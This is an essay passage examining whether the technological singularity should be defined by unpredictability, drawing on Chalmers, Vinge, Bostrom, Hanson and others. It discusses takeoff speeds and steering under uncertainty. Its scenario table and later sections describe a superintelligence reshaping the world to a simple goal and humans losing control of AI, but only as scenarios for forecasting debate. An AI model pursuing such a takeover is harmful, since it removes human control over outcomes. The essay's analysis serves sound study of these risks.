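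Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, avoids the problem by choosing a different definition. He notes a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He uses it for what he considers the core idea, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. His argument has three premises:

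1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. Once there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise applies only if nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. He does not let this condition cover everything that could stop a singularity, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

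Anyone who doubts Chalmers's conclusion can see which premise to attack. Thorstad, for example, would attack the third. Chalmers has to assume that the intelligence of different systems can be compared, which some people deny, and his time limits are so generous that we can infer little from them about speed. But he doesn't define an intelligence explosion as unpredictable, so whether people can predict it or its results remains an open question.

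### Fast, slow or stalled

How fast AI improves itself doesn't determine how well people can foresee the results, or vice versa, although faster progress does give forecasters fewer years of foresight. The table gives an example of each combination of speed and predictability.

| AI progress | People can foresee the main results | People can't foresee the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Within weeks, a superintelligence reshapes the world to fit a simple goal that its makers chose | A superintelligence appears within four days, without warning, and nobody knows what it wants |
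| Slow | Computing power follows Kurzweil's curve until 2045, and people merge with AI as he expects | Over several decades, people and computers form a larger mind whose aims no single person understands |
| Stalled | Software stops improving much, and engineers spend centuries maintaining old programs | AI levels off somewhat above human ability, and events then depend on choices that no human can follow |

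All six combinations are possible. Only the three cases on the right are singularities under the event-horizon definition. They include one in which AI has stopped improving, while the cases on the left include one that transforms the world within weeks. If you learned only that a singularity of this kind had happened, you would know which column the case was in but not which row.

A surprise doesn't imply fast progress either. Sandberg describes a model, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. People notice small differences between human minds but barely notice differences between minds far below the human level. Suppose machines start at zero and gain one point a year, and all humans score between 50 and 52. The machines would seem hopeless for fifty years and then pass the whole human range in two, although their progress had not accelerated.

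Hanson argued in 1998 that the real disagreement with Vinge was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants keep improving their technology for a billion years, they may well build superhuman AI and create a world we find very hard to imagine. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected superhuman AI within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. The event-horizon definition doesn't specify a timescale, so it leaves out the part of Vinge's view that people disputed most.

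Vinge listed three broad possibilities for planning purposes and did not try to get the timing from the definition. The singularity might not happen or might go unrecognized, there might be a hard takeoff, or there might be a soft one. In September 1998 he said which outcomes he would bet on, though he called betting "really foolish now". He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from networks of many small computing devices. He put no singularity second, because people would never learn to manage complex software, and amplified human intelligence and the gradual superorganism tied for third.

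He wrote that his two basic points left the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". They also leave the speed of the takeoff unspecified, and someone who fully accepted the strong claim couldn't even assign probabilities to different speeds.

Vinge's odds came from his beliefs about technology. He explained the stalled case with what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold increase in computer power would then improve software by the same fixed amount. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he suggested how to find out. He would bet on the stall if developers went on treating large systems as conventional engineering, and on the singularity if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods. He thought that in ten or fifteen years the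 most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms.

This was a rather good forecast. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out every rule, began to overtake older methods in image recognition around 2012. The forecast also shows that knowledge of the trajectory has to come from claims that evidence can support or count against, such as Murphy's Counterpoint about how software depends on hardware.

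### Steering without seeing

Bostrom's main objection to the strong claim is practical. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, we can't anticipate how present actions will affect it, and we have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way.

If the singularity is like a black hole's event horizon, people can influence what lies beyond it but can't check the results. An event horizon stops signals from coming out but lets things in. An outsider can drop a rock into a black hole, and the rock may hit someone inside, though the outsider will never see it happen.

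Vinge thought that people should try to steer the transition. His best-known essay, copied in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), begins by asking whether people can guide events if they can't avoid progress toward superhuman intelligence. In 2008 he told David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. But he added that if the transition takes years, what humanity does will clearly be important to the outcome. Whether we can steer would then depend partly on the speed of the takeoff, which the event-horizon definition doesn't specify.

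Bostrom's objection is sound against the claim that the singularity is totally unpredictable. If, as far as anyone can tell, every action leads to the same spread of possible results, there is no reason to choose one action over another. People who like the present might still want to delay the singularity, but they would have no reason to prefer one version of it over another. However, steering requires much less foresight than people might think.

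Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and some safety measure would raise the chance to 52%. Once the measure is in place, a forecaster who answers 52% can expect a Brier score of 0.2496, barely better than the 0.25 scored by someone who always answers 50%. It would take about ten thousand such forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better, and superintelligence arrives only once. For practical purposes, the outcome lies beyond the prediction horizon. But in a population of eight billion, the measure would save 160 million lives on average, which is a strong reason to adopt it.

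People can steer what happens later only if their actions now affect it and they know which outcomes those actions make more likely. In a chaotic atmosphere, opening a window today may affect whether a storm occurs next year, but nobody can tell whether it makes the storm more or less likely. The possible effect on the storm therefore gives no reason to open the window or to keep it shut.

Vinge's 2005 proposal shows how hard the direction can be to judge. He thought a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He therefore wanted people to try for a soft takeoff, partly by amplifying human intelligence so that researchers could keep up with events. His friend Mike Gannis objected that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", and that machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive.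 Vinge accepted that this was a real danger and suggested reducing it by encouraging public research and letting as many people as possible benefit.

This case is better than the window because people can weigh reasons on each side. For instance, Gannis's argument depends on what designers put into the machines, which experiments can partly test. But someone who finds the two sides evenly balanced has no reason to support the proposal, even if its effect would be enormous.

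Bostrom argues that preparing for the future requires some ability to predict it. He is responding to a paper by Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, which recommends preparing without prediction by learning from experience, watching the present closely and building resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that each of these relies on prediction. Lessons from the past are useful only if they will still apply, and knowing what kind of institution will prove resilient takes some foresight. If the strong claim were true, this kind of preparation would fail along with the forecasts.

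Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes inherent unpredictability in its definition but also says that we have no time to lose. It argues that once superintelligence has emerged, it will probably be too late to react, because matters will be out of human hands. This is reasonable, since we can expect to lose control of something without knowing what it will do next. But expecting to lose control is itself a prediction about the period after superintelligence arrives. The argument for urgency therefore works only if that period isn't totally unpredictable, which supports Bostrom's point.

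### The best case for the definition

The event-horizon definition is most useful as a warning against extending curves without asking what produces them. Chislenko recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A child one metre tall at age four would be two metres tall at nine, four at fourteen, and as tall as a giraffe at about sixteen. Nobody makes this mistake about children because everyone knows that they stop growing. A forecaster can make it about AI without noticing, because there is no comparable experience of research after machines take it over.

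The definition also draws attention to whether people are still doing the inventing, which definitions based on speed leave out. Bostrom expected that advanced nanotechnology without superintelligence would make progress very fast by today's standards, but he didn't think this would be a singularity, and Vinge agreed. In 2005 Vinge compared the singularity with the printing press, agriculture and fire, but decided that the closest comparison was perhaps the rise of humans among the animals. The other three gave people powerful new tools, but people went on doing the inventing. He preferred "singularity" to "horizon" partly because he thought "horizon" sounded too much like earlier technological changes, which the flexible human mind had been able to absorb.

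This is a good reason to treat a change in who does the inventing as a major event, but a weaker reason to define that event by a loss of foresight. Who makes progress can be observed at least roughly, as Anthropic tries to do when it estimates how much of its research AI leads. A loss of foresight would become visible only later, when forecasts had failed.

The warning against false confidence also applies to people who are confident that nothing can be known. Forecasters can heed it by identifying which trends depend on human researchers and giving wider ranges for the years after AI replaces those researchers. If they took the event-horizon definition literally, they would give no ranges at all, and governments that have to decide this year what to allow would have to guess.
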